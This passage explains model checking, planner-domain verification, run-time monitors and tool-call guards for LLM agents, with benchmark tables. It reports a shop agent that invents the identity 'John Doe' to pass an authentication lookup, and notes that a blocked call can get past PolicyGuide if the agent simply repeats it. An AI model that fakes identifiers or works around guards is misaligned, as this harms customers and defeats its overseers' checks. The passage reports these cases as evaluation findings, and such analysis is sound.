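This kind of refinement works only for formulas about all paths. *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) presents a three-valued alternative for full CTL. Its models distinguish transitions that may exist from those that certainly do. To prove a formula about all paths (A), the checker considers every transition that may exist, and to prove one about some path (E), it needs a path made only of transitions that certainly exist. If it can neither prove nor refute the formula, it returns "unknown" and refines the model.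 Grumberg concludes that the extra power justifies the extra work.

### Missing events, wrong numbers and wrong labels

A model can also leave out real behaviours by mistake, and checking the model won't find them. Suppose the far van, which always takes 28 minutes in the model, really has a 1% chance of breaking down and arriving at minute 45. Or suppose the near van meets a jam on 20% of its trips instead of 10%. The table compares the rule AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30) with a PCTL requirement that the chance of an on-time drop-off be at least 0.85.

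| In reality | Near van: AG rule | Near van: at least 0.85 | Far van: AG rule | Far van: at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | false | true (0.9) | true | true (1) |
| Jams are twice as common | false | false (0.8) | true | true (1) |
| The far van can break down | false | true (0.9) | false | true (0.99) |

A wrong probability can change the CTL verdict only if it makes a possible event impossible or the reverse. But a missing event can turn a CTL pass into a fail, however rare the event is. The probabilistic verdict can still hold when a rare event is missing, but it depends on the probabilities. The effect of the omission also grows over repeated trips. The far van, for example, would have a 63% chance of breaking down at least once in 100 trips.

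Wrong labels can mislead a checker even when every transition is correct. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent in a simulated shop. A customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up an invented name and postcode, "John Doe" and 12345, and the shop's system accepted them. If a successful lookup makes "authenticated" true, this run satisfies AG(change address → authenticated), although nobody had verified the customer.

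Soundness is usually the easiest condition to meet, since model checkers are mature programs and formally verified plan validators exist. But users sometimes give it up to check a model that is too large to explore completely.

### Checking the planner instead of the plan

A pass covers only one plan, and the same planner may produce a bad plan for the next request. To cover all its plans at once, engineers can check an AG formula on the domain model the planner uses to build them. The domain model is a practical place to start because, according to the preface to ICAPS's *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005), experience had shown that most errors were in domain models, while the planning engine stayed largely the same from one application to the next.

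Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied this idea to planners that command spacecraft. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) expressed a planner's domain model in the input language of the model checker Spin. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues) then automated the translation for Aspen, the planner aboard the Earth Observer 1 satellite. Until then, testers had run the planner with various goals and read perhaps a hundred resulting plans.

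In one small example, a rover drills, sends its results to a spacecraft and charges its battery. Spin checked the claim that the rover never finishes sending, so any counterexample would be a plan.

1. The first counterexample sent the results before drilling, because the sending action didn't require any data in the buffer. The researchers added that condition.
2. Spin then found no counterexample. The rover started with 75 units of power and could gain 25, but drilling took 70 and sending took 30. That left nothing, and the battery had to stay at 10 or above, so no plan could succeed.
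3. With 10 more units at the start and a larger battery, Spin found a plan that drilled first. A further check found no plan that sent results without drilling.

At step 2, the rule "never send before drilling" would have passed simply because the rover could never send anything.

The satellite's own model had more than 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that one activity might write to the data recorder while another was reading from it. Spin explored 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days on one processor, or 8 hours on eight, and found no violation. But it used bit-state hashing, which stores a few bits for each state instead of the whole state. If two states produce the same bits, the checker treats the second as already explored and may miss the states that follow it. The search was therefore a thorough test but not a proof. Havelund and colleagues write of verifying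 the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability" but don't calculate that probability. Their translation also omits durations, so it can check the order of drilling and sending but not a 30-minute deadline.

A domain check can also fail because of a plan that the planner would never return. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, take an example from Smith and colleagues. The goal was to schedule five activities that each produce data, with a buffer that held four blocks. In Spin's counterexample, the only two activities that could free space ran at the start, when the buffer was still empty. The buffer then filled, and the fifth activity never ran. A planner would have discarded this sequence because it missed the goal. An engineer who treated it as a fault might restrict the domain unnecessarily.

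Shrinah and Eder therefore search only for plans that break the safety rule p and also reach the goal. They give the model checker the formula ¬(F ¬p ∧ F goal) and block every transition once the goal holds, so that later violations don't count. They also exclude plans padded with unnecessary actions. A passed check covers only one goal and one starting state, and it depends on the planner finishing its plan before anyone acts on it. An agent that starts acting before its plan is complete can break a rule and never reach the goal, and this method would miss the violation.

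After a check finds a bad plan, the engineer still has to repair the domain. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair by making the forbidden state the planner's goal and editing actions until no plan can reach it. In the paper's example, an application must never be both approved and escalated. The original actions allow this because a plan can submit the application, escalate it, and then approve it directly. One possible edit makes "safe client" a precondition of direct approval.

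Several methods ran on 90 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The fastest succeeded on all 90, and the next best on 49. The fastest method picks one fact that the forbidden state requires and deletes it from the effects of every action that produces it. On the synthetic tasks, this took about 48% more edits than necessary.

The larger problem is that those edits can stop the system from doing its job. In the approval example, the fastest method would stop the workflow from ever recording an approval, or else from ever recording an escalation. Some of the other methods' repairs disabled an action by giving it an impossible precondition, such as a block standing on itself. Pozanco and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the forbidden state became unreachable, and they didn't test whether the system still worked. An engineer could test this by checking that EF approved still holds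 for a safe client.

### When execution departs from the model

If the far van breaks down at minute 10, it enters a state that the model doesn't contain, and the earlier pass no longer applies. A run-time monitor can detect this by comparing each observed state with the next states that the model allows. It can also evaluate the requirement on the run so far, with one of three results:

- Violated: every possible continuation breaks the requirement.
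- Satisfied: every possible continuation meets it.
- Undecided: some continuations meet it and others don't.

In the table, "drop-off" is true only at the moment a passenger gets off, and the clock keeps running.

| Requirement | When "violated" is possible | When "satisfied" is possible |
|---|---|---|
| G(drop-off → time ≤ 30) | at a late drop-off | never |
| F drop-off | never | at the first drop-off |
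| Both of these together | once minute 30 passes with no drop-off | never |
| G(request → F drop-off) | never | never |

Checking requirements together can give a verdict earlier than checking each one separately. At minute 31, with the passenger still aboard, the first rule is undecided because the van might never stop, and the second is undecided because the van might still stop. No continuation can satisfy both rules, so the combined requirement is already violated.

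The last requirement is not monitorable. A requirement is monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation could lead to a definite verdict. Here a later drop-off can always satisfy the outstanding requests, and a new request can always go unanswered. Adding a deadline, such as a drop-off within 60 minutes of each request, lets the monitor detect violations. If the run has a known end, the monitor can instead apply the finite-trace logic LTLf at that point. Branching requirements are harder because a monitor observes only one run. It can confirm EF p when p happens, but it can't confirm AG EF p because the run doesn't show which other options stayed open.

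With a model, a monitor can also warn of violations that haven't happened yet. When the near van is stuck in the jam at minute 15, it hasn't broken the rule, but the only next state in the model is an arrival at minute 41, which would break it. ProbGuard, a system reviewed in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, learns a Markov chain from earlier runs and uses it to predict violations. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms.

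After a warning, the planner can look for a new plan from the current state, but that plan needs its own check, which must include the relevant history. If an operator has already approved isolating a machine, the new model should start with that approval recorded, or the check will wrongly reject the plan. After a breakdown, there may be no plan that meets the deadline, and the dispatcher has to choose the least bad violation.

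### Safe and finished

An agent that refuses every request breaks no safety rules. Safe success rate (SSR) counts only the tasks that an agent completes correctly without a violation:

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ)

For each of the n tasks, success and violation are either 0 or 1.

Dantas and colleagues report results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and conclude that blocking single actions doesn't make whole tasks safe. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low", partly because it comes from one study.

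That study, *The Verifier Tax* by Sah and colleagues, tested two small open models with and without a verifier, which was the same language model with a different prompt. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier also had the written policy. Figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
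|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and it never fell when the verifier was added. The results therefore don't show that blocking made agents less useful. They also don't show that blocking drove agents to unsafe alternatives, since the agent that invented "John Doe" had no verifier. The verifier did clearly increase token use, to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the amount used without it.

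The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. With the verifier in place, that model succeeded in 21.5% of runs, but 20.9% of runs were successes that still involved a violation. This suggests that the verifier and the scoring script counted different things as violations. A verifier can have a high interception rate and still miss the most common fault, which here was invented identifiers.

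*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on the same benchmark. Its system, Agent-C, adds each proposed tool call to the record of the run and uses a logic solver to test whether the extended run still obeys the rules. If it doesn't, Agent-C has the model generate a different call before anything executes. One rule requires the agent to look up the customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to the customer it found. If the agent invented a customer, the call to open the order would fail this test unless the order happened to belong to someone of that name.

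With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's rose from 83.7% to 100%. Agent-C enforces the same rules that the test measures, so the 100% follows from its design. Utility, the share of tasks that the agent completed while following the policy, is more informative. This measure is close to safe success, and it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

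A guard can help or hurt the same model on the same tasks, depending on how the guard works. On the shop tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B had a utility of 25.5% without a guard. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, cut this to 9.6%. AgentSpec, which enforces written rules, raised it to 37.4%, and Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. This comparison can't show whether Agent-C's advantage comes from its exact rules, from generating a replacement call, or from both.

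Checks on tool calls can't catch mistakes that involve no call. In telephone support, for example, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and confirm the result, all in conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that an ideal verifier keeps a procedure valid if and only if it intervenes at every point where the agent could first go wrong. Their system turns the policy into a graph of steps, tracks each request's position in it and gives the agent the next required step before each reply.

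They measured the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four of four attempts, on a newer version of τ-bench:

| Domain | No guard | Check on risky calls only | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Shop | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over the simpler check is in telecom, where the order of steps matters most. But its verifier is a language model that can misjudge whether a step is complete. An agent that ignores the guidance can also get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.
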